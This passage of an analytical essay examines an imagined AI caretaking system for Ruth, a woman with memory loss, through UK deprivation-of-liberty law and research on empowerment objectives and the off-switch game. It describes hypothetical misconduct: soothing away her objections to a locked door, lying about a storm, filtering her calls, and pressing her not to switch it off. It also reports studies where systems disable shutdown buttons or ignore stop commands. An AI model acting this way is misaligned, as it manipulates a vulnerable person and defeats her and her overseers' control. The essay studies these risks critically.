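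Early decisions give some support to both sides. Loomes-Quinn (2026) describes a settled man in his sixties who was not locked in. Everyone involved agreed that his care no longer amounted to a deprivation of liberty, and it is hard to see what he lost as a result. The case of AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism, is more troubling. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists restrictions including locked outside doors, a locked garden gate, window restrictors, cameras and a carer awake beside him day and night. Judge Simon Burrows held that these did not deprive him of his liberty, because they protected him, his home was relatively normal and he took part in life outside it.

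Burrows had worked on the 2014 case as a junior barrister, and he applied the new test with evident misgivings. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AR could show whether he was content, but that this "is not necessarily the same as understanding" the arrangements. Burrows would not have found valid consent if he had needed to decide the point. He also worried about who would keep reviewing the restrictions now that Article 5 no longer required it. In AR's case, the local authority had agreed to pay for an advocate for a year.

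### Both tests at Ruth's door

Suppose Ruth's memory is now much worse, she can no longer make decisions about her care, and the council knows about the system. The system monitors her day and night. In the first three rows of the table, it opens the front door only when someone has come to take her out. No court has ruled on a case like this, so the verdicts are estimates.

| What happens | 2014 test | 2026 test |
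|---|---|---|
| Ruth tries the handle most nights and complains | Deprivation of liberty | Uncertain, because her objections count for it and her own home and the protective purpose count against it |
| She knows about the lock and says she is glad of it | Deprivation of liberty | Probably not |
| She has never noticed the lock and seems content | Deprivation of liberty | Probably not, although she has not consented to it |
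| The door opens, an alarm rings the neighbour, and he walks with her | Depends on whether he would bring her back against her will | Almost certainly not |

The second row supports the new test. If Ruth understands that the door is locked and finds this reassuring, it seems disrespectful to treat her opinion as irrelevant. The test is harder to accept in the third row, because she has no opinion about the lock. A judge might decide, as in AR's case, that the restrictions were too mild to count as confinement, and so never consider consent.

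Government guidance may call for more caution than the table does. In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) advises staff to refer cases where someone seems content at some times and objects at others. It counts trying to leave and pushing carers away as possible objections. Staff should find out what the person understands and wants, rather than whether she complies. The guidance also lists things that can hide a person's wishes, including sedatives, fear of consequences and not wanting to be a burden.

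### A carer that can produce the evidence

That list does not include an AI companion that is good at changing the subject, and no court seems to have considered one. The new test has a weakness when the carer is a machine that learns. If Ruth's contentment counts as evidence that she is not confined, a system that can make her content can also produce that evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. An assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that Ruth accepts the locked door and that she does not. If she accepts it, she will seem content on 90% of visits. If she does not, she will seem content on 20%. After one visit on which she seems content, the probability that she accepts the lock is

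$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 82\%.$$

Now suppose the system has learned to soothe her whenever she gets upset about the door, so that she seems content on 80% of visits even if she does not accept it. The probability after the same visit is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%,$$

which is hardly better than the assessor's starting point. It would take about thirteen independent visits, all of them contented, to provide as much assurance as a single visit did before. The system could learn to do this without anyone intending it, simply because calm evenings earn reward.

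Good human care also produces contentment. MIG's foster mother presumably had a lot to do with MIG's happiness, and the judges were right to count that happiness in favour of the arrangement. Ruth's enjoyment of her evenings should not count against a caretaking system either. Her contentment should count for less if it depends on her not knowing about the lock, or on the system distracting her whenever she thinks of it. To find out whether it does, a person she trusts could show her that the door is locked, explain why, and ask how she feels about it while the system is silent. One visit would not be enough, because she may forget the conversation by the next day.

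In MEG's case, the judges considered both why staff gave her tranquillisers and what the tranquillisers did. This is a useful precedent for judging an AI system's soothing talk about the door. Carers should treat such talk like a drug that can suppress objections, and give a person's calm less weight when the system has just been soothing her. The effect of the talk is a better guide than the system's stated reasons, which may be unreliable.

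Cheering Ruth up makes no difference to the 2014 test, since both of its parts concern what the carers do. But the test can miss confinement that relies on a lie. In applying it, the judges asked what would have happened if MIG had tried to leave. If Ruth's system leaves the door unlocked and falsely tells her that there is a storm outside, she is free to leave in the sense that nothing would stop her, but the system has made sure that she never tries.

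A designer could use the old test to decide when somebody must check on Ruth, and the new one to help decide what should happen next. If the system continuously controlled the door, somebody would visit however happy she seemed, and would then give her wishes heavy weight in recommending what to do. The old test proved unmanageable partly because people had to assess hundreds of thousands of cases. Counting its own locked doors would take a caretaking system almost no effort, though a person would still have to make the visit.

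### Does locking people in protect them?

The case for locking a person in depends on whether it prevents harm, and the evidence from nursing homes is discouraging. According to *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints*, staff in 30 German nursing homes used physical restraints on 26% of about 2,400 residents, with rates ranging from 4% in one home to 59% in another. Residents' needs probably do not differ that much between homes, so much of the variation must come from local habit.

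Nurses mostly justify restraints as a way to prevent falls. The same paper calls their effectiveness questionable and notes that observational studies have linked them to serious injury, death, reduced mobility and lower well-being. These links are weak evidence that restraints cause the harm, because staff tend to restrain the people they think are most likely to get hurt. But by reducing mobility, restraints could cause the falls they are supposed to prevent, since someone who seldom walks gets weaker and less steady.

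A locked front door is milder than a belt, since Ruth can still move around the house. It could nevertheless have a similar effect over a winter. With the invented risks from the night-walk example, a hundred walks alone would lead to one fall on average, and a hundred walks with the neighbour to 0.1. Suppose that a hundred days without walks weaken her enough to raise her daily risk of falling at home from 1 in 500 to 1 in 300. This adds

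$$100 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} - \frac{1}{500}\right) \approx 0.13$$

falls. The lock is much safer than letting her walk alone, but slightly more dangerous than sending for the neighbour. A system that counted only falls outdoors would give the lock a perfect score.

Location trackers and door alarms only partly resolve the choice between locking Ruth in and letting her go out alone. A tracker lets someone find her if she gets lost, and an alarm gives the neighbour time to go after her. Neither prevents a fall on ice, and an alarm is of little use if nobody can come. It is also unclear whether monitoring reduces restraint in practice, so a manufacturer should not assume that a family who buys a tracker will unlock the door. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a research review, cites a study that found no significant relationship between surveillance technology and the use of restraints.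 The review also found the results of staff training programmes inconclusive, partly because of the studies' design. It found more promise in care that anticipates each resident's needs, and it suggests that video monitoring and electronic alerts can add some protection against falls.

Monitoring is intrusive, though it can be less so than the alternative. *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) describes a hearing about a severely disabled woman in her twenties who lives in an annex to her parents' house. A camera above her bed lets a night carer watch her from another room. Judge Burrows, who also heard this case, suggested that a carer would otherwise have to sit in the bedroom staring at her. He accepted the cameras still in use as reasonable and necessary, partly because doctors could use the recordings to study her seizures. The parents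 had already disconnected a bathroom camera that neither the local authority nor her court-appointed representative thought was in her interests.

He held that she was not deprived of her liberty, but that the arrangements greatly interfered with her privacy, which the Convention protects separately. A tracker on Ruth's coat raises the same issue on a smaller scale. It can give her more freedom to go out only if whoever watches the map lets her go to places they would not have chosen.

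### Confinement without locks

Ruth could lose most of her freedom without anyone locking a door. The system could cut her off from other people, make going out tiring, or take over so much that she forgets how to manage alone. The 2026 judgment covers part of this by including isolation and the availability of social contacts among the relevant factors. In AR's case, Burrows added that limits on seeing family and friends could make a placement less like a home and more like a place of detention.

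The system is well placed to record these changes, if its designers require it to. The measures suggested here are untested and would need two safeguards. First, someone Ruth chose while she was well should read the record, because the manufacturer has an interest in what it contains. Second, the figures should stay out of the reward function, or the system may learn to improve them without giving her any more freedom.

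Blocked calls are the easiest to detect. Ruth's phone needs some filter, or the man who wants her house will get through. The system could log every attempted call in either direction, whether it connected, which rule blocked it, and what the system told each side. The number of different people who reach her each month is more informative than the total number of calls, because a daughter who rings every day can keep the total high after everyone else has stopped getting through. If twelve people got through in January and only three of them did in June, someone should ring the other nine to find out why. Whoever reads the log should also check whether callers who have criticised the system get through less often than those who have not.

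Tiring exit procedures are harder to notice because every step can be sensible. Suppose that before the door opens, the system asks whether Ruth has her keys, whether she has taken her pills, whether she has seen the forecast, whether she would rather have tea, and whether it should ring her daughter first. If one attempt in five ends at each question, the share that reaches the street is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

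If she starts to leave on 60% of evenings, she will get outside on about 20%. The system could log when she first asks to go out or reaches for her coat, how many prompts follow, how long the door takes to open, and at which prompt she gives up. To find out whether the questions help her or just wear her down, it could ask only the most important one on randomly chosen safe evenings, if she has agreed to this. A large rise in walks on those evenings would suggest that the questions had been keeping her inside.

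The log should also record each time Ruth asks to turn the system off altogether, how long that takes, and what the system says to her in the meantime, in case it presses her to stay, as some companion apps do. If turning it off would leave her without her tablets, she is not really free to do so, and the manufacturer should make the dispenser work by hand.

Lost skills are the hardest to interpret, because Ruth would lose some of them to her illness anyway. They also expose a gap in the new legal test. The judges held that someone who cannot leave because of her own condition is not being prevented from leaving. They were considering people who are unconscious or profoundly disabled, so the ruling does not easily extend to Ruth. But if the system has handled the keys, the bus times and the route to the shop for three years, she may no longer be able to go out alone, and this may be mistaken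 for a symptom of her illness.

To tell whether she has lost a skill through disuse or illness, the system could record which tasks she does herself and how much help she needs, and compare the tasks it has taken over with those it has left to her. If she still makes tea as well as she did last spring but can no longer dial her daughter's number, which the system has dialled for her since April, disuse is a likely explanation. The comparison isn't conclusive, since making tea may be easier to remember. A better check is to give the task back for a few weeks, with the number in large print beside the phone, and see whether she relearns it.

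## Could the system aim to keep her choices open?

Being able to phone her daughter is useful to Ruth even on days when she doesn't want to call. Several research groups have based objectives for AI systems on this idea. Their systems try to increase what a person can bring about by her own actions, instead of guessing what she wants. The researchers call this ability empowerment.

### Counting what she can bring about

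Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were among the first to test it as a way of helping real people. In slightly simplified notation, the empowerment of a situation $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here $A$ is what the person does, $S'$ is the situation that results, and $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing her action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities she might assign to her actions, so the measure depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

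Suppose that one evening Ruth can reliably bring about four outcomes: watching television, talking to her daughter, going for a walk, or sitting in the neighbour's kitchen. If she chose each equally often, an observer would start with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing her action would remove all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Locking the door would leave only the first two outcomes and reduce her empowerment to 1 bit, so the system leaves the door unlocked, without needing to know how much she enjoys walking.

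The outcome has to depend on her own actions. If the system picked one of the four outcomes at random every evening and arranged it for her, each would still happen on some evenings, but her empowerment would be zero.

The example has two weaknesses. The storm story leaves the score at 2 bits, because Ruth could still open the door if she tried. The example also covers only one evening. Suppose a walk carries a 1 in 100 risk of a fall that would leave her in bed, unable to bring about anything for herself. Unlocking the door raises the score by 1 bit tonight but lowers it by an average of 0.02 bits for each later night the system counts. If the system counts more than 50 later nights, it locks the door to protect her future options. With the neighbour beside her and a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would lock the door only if it counted more than 500.

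### From heavy blocks to computer code

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea's appeal with a robot that operates several doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal settles on B by mistake, whereas one that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she would not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

They then simulated a person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see where she wanted to go. They tested each method in 100 trials with different goals.

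| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred her goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. So empowerment is a safer way to help someone when her wishes are unclear, although it is slower when they are clear.

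Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft with help from a software copilot that cannot see the landing site. One copilot earned reward only for the game's outcome. The other also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable, approximated by how widely ten random continuations of the flight spread out. People landed 33% of the time with the second copilot and 17% with the first. They also rated their control higher with the second copilot, but that difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of questions.

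Exact empowerment is hard to compute in larger worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead used "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of her expected average reward. The proof assumes that she follows the exponential choice rule, can eventually reach every situation, and is equally likely to want any of them. They tested their assistant only with simulated people. In a cramped kitchen in a cooking game, the simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. Their assistant also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

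Effective empowerment is an awkward measure for someone with settled habits. If Ruth makes tea at four o'clock every day, an observer learns nothing new from her action at four, so it adds zero bits to the system's score. The system could raise that score by disrupting her routine.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, make use of this link between habit and low empowerment. They trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a computer program and leave the rest to the programmer. They cut each training program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold:

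$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated probability of the next $i$ pieces of text, and $\eta$ sets the threshold. The assistant therefore tends to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

This training nearly tripled the rate of correct solutions, on average, compared with ordinary fine-tuning when a language model simulated the programmer. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used both the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, and 78% preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. People therefore accepted slightly fewer suggestions (about 17 compared with 21) but had far fewer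 bad ones to dismiss. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain some of the preference. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

A similar assistant could address Ruth's letter to her sister and stop before the part about how she has been. But predictable tasks can still be important for her. Her most predictable actions include making tea and finding her keys, and she could lose these skills if she stops practicing them, whereas a programmer who lets an assistant finish a routine line will still know how to write it next month.

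### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that allows for forgetfulness and false beliefs. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the system estimates $V_g$, the chance that she would reach it given what she knows, how well she plans and how other people behave. Her power in bits is

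$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{\zeta}$$

They set $\zeta$ to 2, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Two goals she is certain to reach if she tries are worth 1 bit, while four that she would reach half the time are worth nothing. Here are some invented figures for Ruth's evening:

| Situation | Chance of reaching each of the four goals | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked, and she always finds her keys | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 bits |
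| Door unlocked, but half the time she cannot find them and gives up | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.32 bits |
| The same, with a hook and a label by the door | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.86 bits |
| Door locked | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Door unlocked, but she believes there is a storm and stays in | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 bit |

The new measure is clearly better than plain empowerment, which gives 2 bits in every row except the locked door. It rewards the system for putting up the hook, and it scores the storm story no higher than the lock.

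It does not rule out every lie, though. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. After a quarrel, for instance, it could tell Ruth that her daughter is longing to make up, and tell her daughter the same about Ruth. If each then rang the other, both would have more power. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the system predicts.

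In the small simulation behind the proposal, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person, and a locked door blocked her way. The robot had no information about which square she wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. That is the right behaviour, but nothing dangerous lay beyond the door and nobody else was affected.

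Keeping one person's choices open can reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to empower one simulated user while a bystander moved around the same grid. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts. Ruth's neighbour could be such a bystander if the system summoned him every night. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. In the paper's basic setting, if Ruth already has a choice between two things, no further gain to her can make up for taking away her neighbour's last such choice.

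### Too many options, or only one

A system that maximises plain empowerment always prefers a longer menu. Ruth might open the fridge and have to listen to forty suggestions for supper. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this because people make more mistakes when there is more to choose from. For a person who follows the exponential choice rule, the best number of options is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

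where $\beta$, as before, measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With $\zeta$ at 2, a $\beta$ of 2 gives six options and a $\beta$ of 1 gives two. The formula counts only her mistakes, so it misses the possibility that she chooses perfectly well but is tired of being asked.

A worse problem appears when $\beta$ is lower still. If Ruth gets what she wants from two options with probability $p$, her power is $\log_2(2p^2)$. With a single option her power is zero, so two options score higher only if $p$ is above 0.71. If the system estimates that she picks correctly 65% of the time, it will choose for her and count this as an increase in her power. The estimate may also be wrong, because $\beta$ cannot be determined from her choices alone. A designer could lower the threshold by bringing $\zeta$ closer to 1, or require the system to offer at least two options in decisions that are Ruth's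 to make.

### Choices she cannot take back

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child. This leaves them with far fewer options for their holidays, but they wouldn't want an assistant to stop them. Similarly, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in the spacecraft experiment, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering kept more options open than landing, but the goal of the game was to land.

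Suppose Ruth wants to sell her house and move in with her sister. She can't go back once she has sold it, so a system that simply counts her later options has a reason to ignore the estate agent's calls. In Heitzig and Potham's approach, living with her sister is one of the goals the system has to keep within her reach. The system may delay an irreversible step and ask whether she is sure, but it eventually has to comply, or she could never reach that goal.

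In the worked example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and waiting leaves her slightly worse off. The best policy is to ask her to confirm once. If her mistakes are independent, only about 1% of confirmed instructions will be wrong. Ruth's mistakes may not be independent. If she tells the system at midnight to accept an offer because she thinks her husband has already moved out, she will probably confirm it a minute later for the same reason. Asking again the next morning would be a better check.

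The example also assumes that the system ignores her power after the present step. According to the 2025 paper, the more weight a system gives to later steps, the more often it asks. A caretaking system is supposed to consider her long-term welfare, so it might keep asking Ruth about the house until she gives up. A designer would need to limit how many times it can ask.

### If she no longer wants to go out

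Suppose the system never locks the door, but talks all winter about how pleasant it is to stay in. By spring Ruth no longer wants to go for walks. She still could, so her plain empowerment stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure also stays the same, because it includes possible goals whether or not she has them. Effective empowerment would fall to 1 bit, but it would fall just as far if she had lost interest in walking for reasons of her own.

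A system that maximises plain empowerment and predicts her behaviour accurately could even prefer this outcome. She keeps all four options every night, and she never falls on the ice because she never uses two of them. Heitzig and Potham's system would not gain from the change, since it plans as though she might have any of the possible goals, but it would not count the change as a loss either. Sharma and colleagues would treat the change as potentially disempowering if the system had substituted its own values for hers, even if its intentions were good.

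One possible fix, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a middle ground between pure empowerment and ordinary value learning, is to learn which goals Ruth has and give those more weight. The system would then not work hard to preserve options she has never cared about, but it would again have an incentive to change her. In the row where she often can't find her keys, suppose the four goals start with equal weight. If she stops wanting the two outdoor goals and their weight moves to the indoor ones, the score rises by 0.68 bits. The system could get all of that gain by persuading her to give up going out, but only part of it by putting a hook for her keys by the door.

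The system could instead treat Ruth's power as a limit rather than a goal. It would pursue something else, such as her considered wishes, but could not let her power fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham point out that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. It probably would be in Ruth's case, since her illness will reduce her power whatever the system does. A fairer limit would compare her power with what it would have been without the system, but this would still not rule out the winter of cosy talk. That would require a separate limit on influence, which brings back the problems with baselines.

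### Help that does not make her need it

These measures also have difficulty with dependence. If Ruth can do everything with the system's help and nothing without it, she still counts as having plenty of power while the system is working.

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tackle dependence in conversation, under the heading "support without dependency". They generated 2,000 artificial dialogues in six categories:

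- **Reassurance dependence:** the user keeps asking for reassurance, and giving it may make her rely on it more.
- **Overprotection:** the system intervenes so much that she has little left to decide.
- **Manipulative care:** it controls her emotionally while appearing to support her.
- **Protective coercion:** it uses fear or guilt to steer her towards safety.
- **Autonomy building:** it supports her in making her own decision, which is the behaviour they want.
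- **Memory consistency:** it respects limits and commitments that she stated earlier.

Four small models learned to score replies from 1 to 5, and a formula combines the scores:

$$U = \text{autonomy} - \text{dependency} - 1.25 \times \text{coercion} + 0.35 \times \text{supportiveness}$$

A separate model, trained to predict from a written profile how vulnerable the user is, produces a "care signal" between 0 and 1. Its predictions correlated fairly well with the labels (0.67). A higher signal makes the system's choice of words less random. The system writes five candidate replies, one of them with the randomness set by this signal, and sends whichever has the highest $U$.

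The full system's average $U$ on 200 test dialogues was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.34 for a model trained directly on pairs of better and worse replies, ranked by the same formula. But about four fifths of the full system's gain over the ordinary model came from lower coercion scores. The dependency score fell only from 2.33 to 2.30, and the directly trained model did equally well on it.

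The care signal's contribution is also unclear. Used alone, it made replies worse (−0.15). Removing it from the full system cut the average to 0.03, which is surprising because the system had chosen the care-conditioned reply in only 34 of the 200 cases. To explain that drop, scores in those 34 cases would have had to fall by an average of more than 2 points.

The same four models chose the replies and graded them, so the gain may partly reflect the models' quirks. Only one person checked the results, comparing 24 pairs and preferring the new system in 14. Choosing at random would favor the new system in at least 14 pairs 27% of the time. Manir and Oates describe this check as a pilot and say the method needs testing on real conversations.

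The right reply also depends on why someone is asking. If Ruth asks five times in an evening whether she has taken her pill, she may be anxious or she may have forgotten the answer. Encouraging her to manage without reassurance could help if she is anxious but would be unkind if she has forgotten. Telling her which window of the dispenser to look at would suit either case.

Heitzig and Potham suggest, more generally, making the system plan as though it might break down or even start working against people. Suppose Ruth has 3 bits of power with the system's full help. If it leaves her some tasks to practise, she has 2.8 bits while it works and 2 when it fails. If it does everything, she has 3 bits while it works and none when it fails. In the 2026 formula, with its three aversion settings at 1, a day on which she has $W$ bits carries a penalty of $2^{-W}$. Practice then has the lower average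 penalty if the system assumes it will be out of order more than about 2.4% of the time, or nine days a year. A real system might fail less often than that, in which case the designer would have to make it overestimate its failure rate for it to favour practice.

The repair also affects whether Ruth can switch the system off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings it disables the destroy button, because losing its help for good would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or would lose too much power while the system is paused. As Ruth comes to depend more on the system, she loses more during a pause, which gives the system a stronger reason to stop her from switching it off.

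## When may it refuse or overrule her?

One morning Ruth pushes away her pills. The system can't make her swallow them, but it could tell her that they are vitamins, keep the front door shut until she takes them, or call her daughter to stand over her. It could also accept her refusal. Always doing so may put her in hospital because she mixed up two packets, but never doing so would leave her no say over what goes into her body. Christian asks what reward function a carer is pursuing when she denies somebody's explicit request. One answer from computer science is that she is pursuing the other person's reward function, which she knows only imperfectly.

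### A reason to leave the off switch alone

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns that answer into what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the rule that determines it, so the machine has to work out the rule from what she does. Her teaching and the machine's learning both increase the shared reward, so the designers don't have to add either as a separate goal. Early versions had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to an environment with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

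*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this framework to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is off, but a machine that is unsure what she wants has a reason to leave the switch alone. Unlike an accidental power cut, her decision to switch it off is evidence that the action would have been bad for her, and so bad by the machine's own objective.

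Suppose Ruth's pills have a 60% chance of helping her by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming her by 10 points. Ruth can feel what they do to her, but the system has only these probabilities. Giving her the pills whatever she decides scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and putting them away scores 0. If she judges perfectly, she takes them when they help and refuses when they harm, so deferring to her scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The system therefore accepts her decision, even though nobody programmed it to respect her.

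Now suppose that she gets it wrong with probability $e$, whether the pills are good or bad. A general formula by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gives the score for deferring:

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4 \times e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

| Chance that Ruth is wrong | Score for deferring | Chance that the pills are good, once she has refused | What the system does |
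|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | Accepts her refusal |
| 0.1 | 5 | 14% | Accepts her refusal |
| 0.3 | 3 | 39% | Accepts her refusal |
| 0.4 | 2 | 50% | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | Overrules her |

The third column shows why the system changes its policy at 0.4. Her refusal is evidence against the pills, but that evidence weakens as she becomes less reliable. At 0.5 her refusal is no more informative than a coin toss, so it doesn't change the system's assessment of the pills.

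### Everything depends on its estimate of her

The system lets the woman decide about her pills if it estimates her error rate at 0.39, but overrules the same woman about the same pills at 0.41. The cut-off also falls as the system becomes more confident that the pills are good. When the possible gains and losses are equal in size, the cut-off is 1 minus the probability that the pills are good, so a system that is 95% sure of them overrules anyone it expects to be wrong more than 5% of the time. A system that is certain overrules anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

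Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give a case where it seems right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Ruth, who has early memory loss, is somewhere between the two, and exactly where depends on the decision.

Small errors in communication can matter as much as errors of judgment. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. It believes the stay is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright scores 40 on average, and asking her first scores 40.5 if the assistant always hears her correctly. If it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking scores higher.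 An assistant that reasons this way could stop asking Ruth if its speech recognition struggles with her voice when her dentures are out.

The system also needs a basis for its estimate, and as with the shopping channel, it can't tell her wants from her mistakes by looking only at her choices. If it instead compares her decisions with what it thinks is good for her, it counts disagreement as incompetence. Suppose it has recorded 2 mistakes in her last 10 decisions, and she refuses the pills four mornings in a row. If it counts each refusal as a mistake, her record becomes 6 in 14, or 43%, and it overrules her on the fifth morning even though nobody has learned anything new about her memory or the pills.

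A single error rate also fails to distinguish taking a harmful pill from refusing a good one. If Ruth never takes a harmful pill but refuses good ones at rate $e$, deferring scores $6 - 6e$, and the system should accept her refusals until she turns down two thirds of the good pills. A designer who uses one rate for both mistakes will overrule a merely cautious woman too soon.

The game also has no penalty for overruling her. If it subtracts 5 points for the distress and lost trust Ruth suffers when she is deceived or pressured, overruling her scores −3. Deferring is then the best policy up to an error rate of 0.6, and beyond that the system should put the pills away. This helps, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

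Another obvious remedy is to make the system less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to wait, but that exaggerating it makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that their game gives the machine no other way to learn what is good for the person, a limitation that matters in a house full of sensors. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026), reviewing this work, concludes that deference depends on the machine's uncertainty, the person's rationality, and what other information is available.

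Ruth and the system will usually have different information. Ruth knows the pills make her feel sick, for example, while the system has a record that the doctor halved the dose on Friday. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine may then have reason to act without asking even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a user knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and her assistant has code for deleting files that is written for one version. Code for the older version does little harm on the wrong computer, but code for the newer version can crash it. If the assistant always asks before running its code, the pair average 1 point. If it asks only when it has the newer code, they average 1.75.

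Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine never needs to defer to a person if it observes everything she observes, or if she communicates all of it to the machine. Under their theory, if Ruth told the system everything she noticed about the pills, it could decide alone. A designer cannot reliably make the system defer more by giving it less information, because in some cases this makes it defer less.

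All these results assume that the system's model of Ruth is broadly correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied machines with a 10% chance of having a sign error in their reward function. A faulty machine ignored the instruction to shut down because it calculated that continuing was better for the person. Building in obedience to the stop command solved the problem only when the machine couldn't find a way around the switch. Recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes an equally demanding assumption, that the person knows her own objective. Ruth may not know hers on some mornings.

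### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants. If its model of her is accurate, the inferring robot does at least as well on average, and better when she is not perfectly rational. For example, if Ruth mistakes her heart pills for an old prescription and tells the system to throw them out, an obedient robot will do so. But the better the inferring robot knows what she wants, the less it obeys her, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen itself.

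That advantage can disappear when the model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Suppose the pills make Ruth's hands shake, so she can no longer knit. If the system has no information about knitting, her refusal to take them looks like confusion. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage, because the robot became more obedient and still learned what the person wanted. A designer should therefore err on the side of including too many possible reasons for a refusal rather than too few.

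Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often its model could have explained the first order it received. Unless the model could nearly always have done so, it is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. If Ruth's system cannot explain her refusals, then, it should look for an error in its model of her before concluding that she is wrong. Obeying her for ten mornings would be reasonable if she were refusing a vitamin, but reckless if she were refusing insulin. Overall, Milli and colleagues advise that robots err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

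### Mill's bridge

The scores estimate who is more likely to be correct about her pills, but a person can be wrong about them 45% of the time and still be entitled to refuse them.

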